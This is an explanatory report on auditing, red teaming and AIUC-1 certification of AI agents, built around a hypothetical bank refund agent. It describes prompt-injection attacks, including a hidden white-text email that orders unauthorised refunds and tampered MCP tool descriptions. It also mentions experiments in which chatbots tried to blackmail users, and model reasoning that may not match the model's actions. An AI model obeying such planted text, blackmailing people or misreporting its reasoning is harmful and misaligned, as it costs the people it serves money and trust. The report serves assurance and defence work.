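# Auditing, red teaming and compliance validation services for AI agent infrastructure

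## What is examined, and who sells the examination

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, usually through tools such as a database query or a payment system. Companies that sell or use agents now pay outside firms to examine the agents and the systems around them. Some of these firms perform audits, checking evidence against stated criteria. Others do red teaming, attacking the system as an adversary would, within agreed limits. A third service, compliance validation, is checking that the safeguards required by a law, standard or contract exist and work. Practitioners call these safeguards "controls", and they use "assurance" as the general name for independent work that gives others justified confidence in a claim about a system. The trade is young and borrows most of its methods from financial auditing and computer security.

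Buyers usually encounter these services during third-party risk assessment, when they examine the risks a supplier brings. For example, a bank might be considering a customer-service agent that reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The software vendor gives the bank a certificate, an auditor's report and a summary of an attack test. The bank's risk department then has to work out what these documents prove about an agent that would answer the bank's customers and spend the bank's money.

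### The layers of a refund agent

The core of such an agent is a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, divides the loop into planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome, repeated until the task is done. A large language model does the planning, and ordinary software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. In the example, an email about a broken kettle arrives, the model generates a request for the order record, and the software fetches it. With the record as input, the model then generates a request for a €40 refund, which the payment system pays.

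Everything around the model that lets the agent act is its infrastructure. An examiner has to consider the model and the infrastructure together, because a fault in any layer can end in a wrong payment or a leak:

| Layer | In the refund agent | One thing that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The language model that picks each step | The model's developer retires a version, and the new one grants claims that the old one refused |
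| Instructions | The vendor's prompt and the refund policy | Two rules conflict, and the agent follows the more generous one |
| Retrieval and memory | Policy documents and notes on past emails | The agent stores a customer's false claim and later treats it as fact |
| Tools and connectors | Order lookup, payment | The agent calls the payment tool with the wrong order number |
| Identities and permissions | The account under which the agent reaches the payment system | The account can refund any sum, though €100 would cover nearly every case |
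| Orchestration | The software that runs the loop and passes work between agents | A step times out, the software repeats it, and the customer gets two refunds |
| Human approval points | Staff sign-off for large refunds | Staff face hundreds of requests a day and stop reading them |
| Logs | Records of emails, tool calls and payments | The log keeps the agent's explanation and omits the tool call |
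| Hosting | The cloud service where all this runs | Weak separation between clients exposes one client's emails to another |

*Response to Consultation* contains a similar inventory. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs the AIUC-1 certification scheme for AI agents, submitted the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argues that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment has appropriate controls. That seems clearly right for the refund agent, where eight of the nine layers lie outside the model. No single party controls all nine. The model's developer decides when to retire a version, the vendor writes the instructions, and the bank sets the refund limit and staffs the approval queue. An examiner hired by the vendor will tend to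 look only at the layers the vendor controls.

Logs are especially important because examiners use them to check the other layers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of audits, points out that the system under audit usually generates the evidence, and that the agent, its provider or its host could alter it. AIUC is concerned that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps that led to its action, so it would have examiners rely on execution records: what the agent read, which tool it called with which parameters, under whose identity, who approved the action, and what followed.

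### Prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol

An attacker who wants money from the refund agent only needs to write to it. The attacker adds a line below the complaint about the kettle, in white type on a white background, stating that a supervisor has approved refunds for the last five orders and that the agent should pay them now. The agent may follow that line as if the vendor had written it. Planting text in what an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection.

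Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, with no strict separation between instructions and data. Developers can only label some of the text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate whatever anyone types. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection, and warns buyers against any product whose seller claims to stop it. The article recommends limiting the damage with fixed checks, outside the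 model, on what the agent can do. One rule of thumb is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

Read strictly, that rule would forbid the refund agent, because strangers write the emails and strangers must not have the payment tool. The vendor can limit the tool so that a stranger's control over it would cost little, by allowing refunds only to the card that paid, never above the price of the order, and with a daily cap. An examiner can verify each of those limits in the code, but nobody can verify in the same way that the model will ignore the line in white type.

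The agent reaches its tools through connectors, many of which now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explained at the release in November 2024 that developers previously had to build a separate connection for every data source. With MCP, a developer puts the data or tool behind an MCP server, and AI applications acting as MCP clients can connect to it. The order database could sit behind one server and the payment system behind another, each run by a different company.

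*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls the protocol the standard method for this job and describes a July 2026 revision that tightened its login rules. Client software must now check which login service issued a response, which blocks attacks that rely on confusing one service with another. Companies can also manage access to their MCP servers centrally. These changes help determine who may connect, but they don't establish whether the text a server returns is safe for an agent to read. A careless or hostile MCP server gives an attacker another place to plant instructions.

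### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Security teams already have ways of approving software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes penetration testing (hiring experts to break into a system with permission), SOC 2 reports (accountants' reports on a service company's controls) and security certification as mature and widely adopted. These methods still apply to the refund agent's payment system and hosting, which are ordinary software. The part that reads emails and decides what to do is harder to approve. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits agents, notes that security teams now have to approve systems that behave differently on every run, hold credentials and act on untrusted input.

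Variation from run to run limits what a test can prove. Reid and colleagues distinguish the ability to succeed under given conditions from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials, and they note that small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour. If the agent wrongly makes a payment in response to one in 200 emails that use a certain trick, a tester who tries the trick 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.995 to the power of 20), yet the agent would make about 50 wrong payments for every 10,000 such emails. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 200, the tester needs roughly 600 runs in a row without a failure. That figure assumes the attempts are independent draws from a fixed set of emails, so it gives less assurance against a real attacker, who rewords the email until something works.

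A passing test result can also become outdated when the developer updates the model, the vendor rewrites the prompt, or the bank connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and report that model providers have swapped in weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded.

AIUC's remedy starts with writing down the agent's operating envelope: the tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which it is authorized to work. A material change is one large enough to put an earlier test or approval in doubt, such as a new model version, a higher refund limit or a new group of customers. AIUC generally prefers a targeted retest to a full one, provided the institution can show which parts the change leaves unaffected. That is probably manageable for a new tool but much harder for a new model, because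 the model is involved in every decision the agent makes.

### Audit, red teaming and compliance validation

Labels are a poor guide to what a buyer is getting, so the bank does better to ask what the examiner did. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found people using auditing, red teaming, evaluation and assurance so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware objects to "AI audit" because the phrase could also describe an auditor who uses AI. "Assurance" is a regulated term in many cases, so her company writes "evaluation report" instead.

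In compliance validation, the examiner starts from a list of required controls. For the refund agent, these might include a restriction to approved tools, a refund limit and a record of every tool call. The client gets back the list with the evidence for each item and any gaps. It learns, for example, that a refund limit exists and that the software enforces it. The examiner does not judge whether €5,000 is a sensible limit unless the standard gives a figure, and does not look for dangers that the standard's drafters failed to foresee. Requirements can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

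The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria, which it treats as broader than showing that a system meets specified requirements. An auditor of the refund agent might draw 60 refunds from the past six months, trace each one from email to payment, compare it with the written policy and interview the staff who approved the large ones. The client receives a report that sets out the scope, criteria, findings and conclusion. Such sampling shows how the controls worked on the cases that came up. It is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet, and even weaker evidence about whether a client is being deceptive. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud.

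Red teamers would send the email with the white type, and then a few hundred variations on it. If they follow the practice of penetration testers, their report ranks the weaknesses by severity, demonstrates realistic routes of attack and recommends fixes, often over several rounds. This is the most direct evidence the bank can get about prompt injection. But while a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may reflect either a sound agent or a mediocre team, and the worst failure that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. Constructing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to also remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*. A red team also won't find out whether the approval staff read what they approve unless the client asks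 for it.

One examination can combine all this work. AIUC sketches a case much like that of the refund agent, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence begins with the settings that restrict tools and amounts, and the records of tool calls. An assessor then tries to make the agent act outside its authority. The report gives the criteria for passing, the findings, the repairs and retest, and the remaining risk. The bank still decides whether that risk is acceptable.

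The bank often receives an attestation or a certificate. An attestation is an auditor's signed report on a claim or a set of controls, such as a SOC 2 report. In a certificate, the issuer states that a system or organisation met a published set of criteria at a given time. A certificate's scope matters. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and Sensiba notes that it does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. In accreditation, a separate organisation checks that an auditor or certification body is competent and impartial.

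AIUC insists that certification differs from assurance about a specific deployment, and that neither guarantees safety. The claim is somewhat more credible because AIUC itself issues certificates, although the extra review it recommends would also create work for firms like those that audit for its scheme.

### Who sells the work, who pays and what they see

Nobody seems to have a firm count of the sellers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in one passage and estimates 161 UK-based assurance firms in another, presumably using different definitions. It also describes the quality of their goods and services as unclear.

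The most established sellers are accounting and assessment firms that have added AI to an older business. Schellman, a US accounting firm specialising in technology compliance, sells SOC reports, ISO certification and AI red teaming. It audited the agents of the automation company UiPath for AIUC-1 and, in May 2026, the agents of Fieldguide (2026), which accounting firms use in audit and advisory work. Sensiba is provisionally accredited for AIUC-1 while an observed first audit is under way, and it lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow auditors. The British standards organisation BSI offers the part of the audit covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

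Among the Big Four accounting firms, PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI, which covers governance, data sourcing and clients' own testing and monitoring, while EY has been extending its SOC reports and attestation work to AI systems. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification in October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

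The company under examination usually pays these firms and gives them considerable access. Sensiba explains that an AIUC-1 auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, and they note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about a White House agreement on AI, Desai (2026) also discusses who audits the AI auditors, and discloses that Schellman sells the services under discussion.

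Specialist red-teaming firms and security vendors mostly work for whoever builds or runs the agent. Some supply people to attack it, and others sell software that the client's engineers use to attack it. BotGauge (2026) launched such software in November, with more than 200 attack strategies. It traces the prompts and tool calls behind each failure and turns the failure into a test for every later release. Retesting each release fits the view of OWASP, a nonprofit software-security foundation, that red teaming should continue throughout a system's life (*AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026*, 2026). A tester with such traces sees far more than one with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs.

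The cheaper offerings should be used with care. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* includes a six-question readiness check, which the company describes as informal and not a certification. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 agents for security. It is labelled "independent", but Adversa AI is a security vendor. The bank might use the ranking to draw up a shortlist, but probably shouldn't use it for much else.

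Governance-software companies sell a place to keep the evidence. Credo AI offers registries of a client's AI uses, models, vendors and agents, along with tools for scoring risk, assessing suppliers and preparing for audits. In September 2026 it added AIUC-1 to its product. The client, which can be either the vendor or the bank, pays for the software. The software has only the information that staff enter and connected systems report, so a registry might list an owner and a current certificate for the refund agent while the agent is paying refunds in response to instructions hidden in white type.

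Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Transluce focus on the most advanced models and the companies that develop them. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this field in January 2026, and their many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. Philanthropy and payments from AI developers fund the field. Most evaluators had only black-box access. They rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment, and they depended on the developers' goodwill for future access.

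For the bank, the nonprofits' findings bear mainly on the model, which is the first layer of the refund agent. The model also matters to everyone who examines the other layers. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on somebody else's model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too, and audits as deep as they have in mind did not yet exist when they wrote.

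## AIUC-1: a certification scheme for AI agents

AIUC, a venture-backed American startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 and promotes it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". Sensiba reports that AIUC developed the scheme with the Cloud Security Alliance, a Stanford laboratory and MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, and that more than 250 security leaders from large companies back it. Schellman put the number of these backers at just over 60 when it became the first authorised auditor. This backing suggests that buyers want such a scheme, but it is weak evidence of how well AIUC-1 works.

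### Requirements and controls

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its submission to the Financial Stability Board, has 53 numbered requirements in six domains. AIUC had retired two of them by then, leaving 51 in force:

| Domain | Requirements in force | One that matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data the agent can reach (A003) |
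| B. Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection (B001) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test changes internally before deployment (C002) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the agent's activity (E015) |
| F. Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks (F001) |

AIUC lists about 180 controls under these requirements and labels each one "should" or "may". Roughly two-thirds are "shoulds". For certification, AIUC distinguishes mandatory from supplemental controls. The controls its submission calls supplemental appear in the release as "mays", so the "shoulds" seem to be the mandatory ones. A few whole requirements are optional. Others depend on what the agent can do, so a vendor whose agent writes no software presumably doesn't have to meet the requirement on secure code.

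A buyer should check these labels before judging the scheme by the total. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is labelled "may". Flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to pause or stop the agent are both optional requirements. Going by the July text, the refund agent could therefore be certified even if nobody reviews refunds before the money is sent.

Some of AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board goes further than its own scheme. AIUC wants financial institutions to rely on execution records and to give every agent a unique, attributable identity. Under AIUC-1, a vendor "should" log tool calls but only "may" record the full chain of execution, including approvals and work passed to other agents. Similarly, it "may" make logs tamper-evident and give agents unique identities. AIUC may have judged that too few vendors could meet stricter requirements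 yet. A bank that agrees with the advice will have to ask the vendor about these controls separately.

### From scoping to renewal

Sensiba begins the certification process by defining the product or agent to be certified, identifying the key people and reviewing the system's architecture. Schellman says a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. The bank's vendor would therefore certify the refund agent before, say, a tool that summarises complaints.

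The next step is a gap assessment, which compares the company's existing safeguards with the requirements. Schellman says AIUC's staff do this with the company. They gather policies, technical documentation and testing procedures, then help the company address the gaps. Sensiba says the company works with its accredited auditor throughout, including on identifying gaps. It matters who did this work for a particular certificate, because people who helped design a safeguard may be less likely to find fault with it. If AIUC did it, then AIUC helped the company prepare, tested the result and decided whether to issue the certificate.

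AIUC carries out the technical tests. Its submission lists six requirements for which outside testing supplies the evidence, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and tool calls. Sensiba mentions thousands of adversarial prompts. The vendor fixes the problems the tests reveal, and a retest shows whether the fixes worked.

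The accredited auditor examines the controls, and AIUC reviews the assessment materials before issuing the certificate. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, divide the evidence into adversarial tests, technical controls that an auditor checks in the code, and policies. The report runs to about 100 pages and supposedly replaces around 70% of the questionnaires vendors and buyers usually exchange, though that figure comes from people who sell the service. The report's length is a good reason to request it, since a certificate can't convey much of what it contains.

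Schellman says the process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. That's short for judging whether a control works over time. For instance, AIUC-1 calls for at least quarterly reviews of who can access the AI system. In eight weeks, an auditor might see one such review or none, and would need older records to check whether the company does them regularly.

After a company is certified, AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the company has a new audit every year. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Zeltser is a cybersecurity executive who has also written about earlier certifications, including SOC 2.

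If the vendor switches to a new model the day after a quarterly retest, requirement E004 says an accountable person must approve the change, and C002 requires the vendor to test the new version internally before deploying it. The listed controls do not include telling AIUC or the auditor, although a certification contract could require that. The first outside test of the new model may therefore come almost three months after it starts paying refunds.

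For smaller changes, much depends on what the vendor counts as material. AIUC's example of a threshold is a 10% change in performance on evaluations. If a change in how the agent retrieves policy documents reduced its correct decisions from 99 in 100 to 90 in 100, performance would fall by about 9%, which is below the threshold, but wrong decisions would increase tenfold. A bank would do better to set a threshold for the error rate.

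### The refund limit, from requirement to evidence

Requirement D003 calls for safeguards that stop tool calls from executing unauthorised actions, accessing restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. AIUC describes a hypothetical unauthorised refund and cites four controls under D003 and a test under D004. It names the type of evidence for each, and the refund agent's vendor would have to supply the details.

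D003.1 covers tool authorisation and validation. The vendor could show the auditor a configuration that lets the agent call two functions, order lookup and refund, on two approved MCP servers, along with the code that checks the parameters of each call before execution. A good check compares the order number with the account of the customer who wrote in, and the amount with the price paid, so it would catch a refund on a stranger's order. Code that only confirms the amount is a number also validates parameters, but it would miss that refund. AIUC does not specify which comparisons to make, so detecting a weak check depends largely on how closely the auditor reads the code.

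D003.2 covers rate limits and transaction caps. The evidence is the setting itself, preferably with a record of a call that the software refused. AIUC-1 doesn't specify figures for these limits. If the vendor caps each refund at €100 and allows ten refunds a minute, the agent could still pay out €1.44 million in a day, even if both limits work perfectly. An auditor might well object to that, but the wording of the requirement doesn't oblige the vendor to choose lower limits, so the bank needs to see the numbers to know its exposure.

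D003.3 concerns tool-call records. An auditor could sample refunds from the payment system and look for each one in the agent's log. An auditor who instead started from the log and traced entries to payments would miss any payment the log omits.

D003.4, human approval for sensitive actions, is one of the optional controls (the "mays"). If the vendor has selected it, the auditor can examine the approval settings and a sample of decisions. If not, the bank can still build its own approval queue, but the vendor's certificate will provide no evidence about that queue.

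In the test, D004.1, an assessor tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. AIUC-1 requires the test at least every three months. The assessor could send the refund agent the email with white text asking for refunds on the last five orders. Each refund would use an approved tool, concern the customer's own order and stay under the cap. The controls in D003.1 and D003.2 would therefore allow all five unless the validation code also checked whether the customer had returned the goods.

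The best argument for combining an audit with a test is that each can find problems the other misses. An auditor who reviewed only the settings would find each control present and working, while the assessor would find that someone could still extract money by email. But an assessor who doesn't think to try a stranger's order number would miss the weak validation code, which an auditor could spot by reading it.

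### What the 2026 releases ask of infrastructure

In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged the requirement on approving system changes into the one on accountability, and the requirement on transparency reports into the one on transparency policy. These changes appear to be administrative. The July release contains more substantial requirements for the infrastructure around the model, and the division between "should" and "may" has practical consequences for those requirements.

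For MCP servers, the "shoulds" mostly concern connections. The vendor should restrict the agent to approved services, with MCP servers among AIUC's examples, and should authenticate callers and encrypt traffic. Most of the defences against an approved server that later becomes malicious are "mays", including monitoring tool definitions for unauthorised changes. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which the model reads as part of its input. Whoever controls the payment server could add an instruction to that description after approval, and a secure connection would not prevent this. Checking the data that goes into and comes out of MCP tools is also a "may", as is running the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks.

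AIUC treats agent identity similarly. A vendor "should" limit the agent's data access, and AIUC suggests doing so by task, context and user role. The vendor "may" also give each agent a cryptographically verifiable identity, grant permissions only for a specific subtask, and stop an agent from silently inheriting elevated permissions from the agent that directs it. Control over inheritance would matter if the vendor later split the refund agent in two, with one agent paying refunds and directing another that reads emails. Without that control, the email reader could end up with payment rights that it doesn't need and that an attacker could exploit.

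Under requirement E009, the vendor should log third-party connections, with details such as who connected, when, from which address and to which resources. Alerts on unusual patterns are optional, so a vendor could have a complete record of an intrusion that nobody noticed at the time.

Requirement B010 applies specifically to agents that write software, and A008 is a related requirement on credentials. Each has the last number in its domain, so AIUC probably added them after the first version. The vendor should steer the agent toward safe patterns, such as the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, and should keep passwords and access keys out of generated code. It should also prevent dependency risks, for example by checking that a software package exists before the agent includes it. Models sometimes make up plausible package names, and an attacker can publish malicious code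 under such a name.

AIUC-1 is revised quarterly but audits are annual, so if the auditor applies the release in force at the time, a certificate close to renewal will rest on criteria three or four releases old. Two vendors could hold valid certificates on the same day although only one had to meet a new requirement. AIUC's submission recommends that an assurance record name the version of the criteria, the configuration examined, the test dates and any open findings. The bank should check that version before treating two certificates as equivalent. AIUC can partly compensate by adding new attacks to its quarterly tests, but most requirements are checked in the annual audit.

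### How firms become auditors

AIUC accredits the auditors. The first was Schellman, which had earlier been the first firm that ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba received provisional accreditation during a witness audit, a real audit that the accrediting organisation observes. Full accreditation depended on Sensiba completing that audit to the scheme's standards, and Sensiba (2026) announced it on 4 November.

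A witness audit is a sensible requirement because it tests how a firm audits an actual agent, which an application form cannot show. But it is only one audit, and a firm that does well with a simple customer-service agent may struggle with a system in which several agents write and run code.

BSI calls its part of the work the Operational Controls Audit, which covers governance, policies, processes and controls. Sensiba puts more emphasis on production code, configuration and logs when it describes the auditor's job. The two firms may do the same work and describe it differently. But somebody would have to read the refund agent's validation code to discover that it is weak, so the bank should check the report to see whether the auditor read it.

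### Certified products

Certified products include agents from UiPath and Fieldguide. BlackLine, whose software helps companies reconcile accounts and close their books, earned certification in the autumn. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported on 18 November that BlackLine described itself as the first agentic financial operations platform to earn the certificate. That claim depends on how narrowly the category is defined, since Fieldguide also serves accountants.

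Sellers can overstate what a certificate proves. BlackLine, for example, promotes its Verity AI agents by citing its ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certifications and promising customers and their auditors "complete confidence in every AI-generated output". Neither certificate can support that promise. The tests cover a sample of situations, and AIUC itself says certification does not guarantee safety, so a customer's accountants still have to check the reconciliations.

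Buyers may also come across a mark from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that keeps a public registry called STAR. Suppliers use the registry to publish security self-assessments and the results of outside assessments. The mark is useful mainly for finding these documents. A self-assessment is much weaker evidence than an outside audit, so the bank should check which kind the entry contains and which product it covers.

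### Scope and the choice of auditor

Zeltser criticises the freedom the scheme gives vendors. He argues that because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and deployment context to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor from firms that AIUC itself has accredited.

He is right that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", at least as of the July 2026 release, which uses the term throughout. That same month, however, AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board. It described an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, select, sequence and execute actions. AIUC also proposed a separate term, "agentic system", for everything through which agents operate, including tools, permissions and human oversight.

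Adding these definitions to AIUC-1 would help in marginal cases, such as a vendor that wants to certify a simple chatbot as an agent. It would probably do little to stop vendors from selecting favourable agents or configurations for certification. A vendor with five agents could still certify the safest one and put the badge on its home page, since Schellman only suggests starting with the riskiest. The vendor could also submit the refund agent with a €50 limit and sell it to the bank with a €5,000 limit.

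AIUC says that a certificate applies to an identified system, and that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured and controlled the agent properly. That's a fair reply, but it is little help to a buyer who sees the badge without reading the scope statement. Zeltser suggests checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the scope is given only as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

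Zeltser also advises looking closely at the testing behind domains C and F, where he thinks documentation alone can satisfy a requirement. The July release supports his criticism of domain F, whose two "shoulds" call for the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The criticism fits domain C less well, because three of its requirements specify outside testing every quarter.

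Vendors choose their own auditor, and Zeltser worries that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. But according to the notes to Zeno.FM's episode, nobody can turn AIUC-1 into a commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. This argument has some merit, because AIUC runs the tests itself and a vendor can't avoid them by choosing a different auditor.

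But the reply covers only the tested part of the scheme. A lenient auditor could still accept the poor validation code or skip the comparison between payments and logs. Whether an agent passes is also less clear-cut than the notes suggest, since someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable. And even with thousands of attempts, each technique may be tried only a few times. If AIUC divided 3,000 prompts equally among its six tested requirements and used 20 techniques for each, every technique would get 25 attempts. A technique that works once in 200 tries would then have an 88% chance of going unnoticed.

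AIUC also does all the testing for AIUC-1, so an attack it overlooks could work against many certified agents at once. In its own submission, AIUC warns that concentration in a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

On the accreditation of auditors, Zeltser contrasts AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, where separate bodies accredit the certifiers, and with SOC 2, which the AICPA governs. Several AIUC-1 auditors answer to outside bodies for their other work. ANAB has accredited Schellman and Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI holds accreditations for the same standard from American, Dutch and British bodies. This is decent evidence that the firms know how to run an audit, but the accreditations are for a different standard.

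AIUC has reasons to be strict with its auditors. A scandal would damage the certificate's reputation, and AIUC's founders argue that losses on certified agents would hurt its insurance business. But AIUC also earns more if more audit firms bring in clients. The arrangement would be easier to trust if an outside body could inspect audit files and suspend firms. The AICPA, which joined AIUC in a certification offering in October, would be an obvious candidate.

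## ElevenLabs: from test results to an insurance policy

AIUC designed its AIUC-1 certificate partly to help companies buy insurance. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Businesses use its agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, and ElevenLabs says more than three million have been deployed. The agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to earn the certificate.

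### What AIUC tested and what ElevenLabs published

AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described how they build such tests in a November 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, titled *Underwriting Superintelligence*. They start with a database of incidents, which includes Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy and more speculative entries, such as experiments in which chatbots tried to blackmail users. AIUC sorts the incidents by type of harm and method of attack, adds recent jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and tests the product on the resulting scenarios.

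ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment", but gives no pass rate. The figures probably exist. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a later guide on ElevenLabs' site, says that certification produces pass and fail rates for each risk category and that the client receives a full breakdown. A bank considering an ElevenLabs agent should ask for that breakdown.

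The agents may not have passed every test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance whose lead author works for AIUC, explains that certification requires a product to reach certain benchmarks. A product can usually reach a benchmark despite some failures. If ElevenLabs' agents had failed 58 of the tests, they would still have passed 99%, and the company could have described the result as robust.

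It's also unclear which agents AIUC tested. Customers give their agents different instructions and connect them to different tools, so nobody could have tested all three million configurations. If the bank connected a refund tool to an ElevenLabs agent, the platform's 5,835 tests would provide little evidence about that tool. Limebear says customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met and can then certify their own agents. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, did so in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests.

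### What 5,835 tests can show

Suppose the agents passed all 5,835 tests, which is a generous assumption. If an agent fails a proportion p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below 3/5,835, or about 0.05%.

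That figure averages over all 14 categories. If AIUC divided the tests equally, about 417 covered data leakage, and the limit for that category alone rises to 0.7%. The tests may also not be fully independent. If AIUC wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one about 58 times, and an agent that passed one version always passed the others, the 5,835 tests would provide only as much evidence as 100.

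| Evidence, with no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,835 tests | 0.05% | 5% | 40% |
| One category, about 417 tests | 0.7% | 51% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 distinct scenarios | 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These are the highest failure rates compatible with a perfect score, and the true rates could be much lower. But even the lowest limit in the table, 0.05%, would allow up to about 1,500 failures a day if it applied to ordinary calls and each of ElevenLabs' three million agents took one call a day.

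The table's figures assume that each attack is drawn independently from the tested distribution, but a real attacker rewords attacks that fail. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the success rate could jump from 0.05% to nearly 100%. The attacker may also use a technique invented after the tests, which the 5,835 results don't directly measure.

Kvist describes deciding when to stop testing as a judgment about cost and confidence, guided by what the market will pay for. That seems realistic, but it means the number of tests depends partly on the budget.

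### What the policy covers and who would pay

TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, lists data leakage, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss among the risks covered. Companies name their top three to five risks and buy cover for those, so two companies with the same certificate may have quite different policies. The refund agent's vendor might insure against invented refund policies and data leaks but leave out unauthorised payments. Its insurance might then not cover the losses from the email with white text.

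Traditional insurers carry the risk on their balance sheets, according to TBPN Digest, but ElevenLabs calls them only "leading insurers". AIUC also kept its insurance partners' names private at its launch (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Fortune). More is known about a later client, the coding platform Lovable. Its certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's of London, as Stan (2026) reported in August in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. But Lloyd's is a marketplace where separate syndicates take on risks, so its name alone doesn't identify who would pay Lovable's claims, let alone those of ElevenLabs.

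ElevenLabs hasn't announced the policy's limit, price or exclusions either. AIUC said at its launch that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If a single $50 million limit covered ElevenLabs' whole platform, and one fault affected all three million agents, the insurers would pay at most about $17 per agent.

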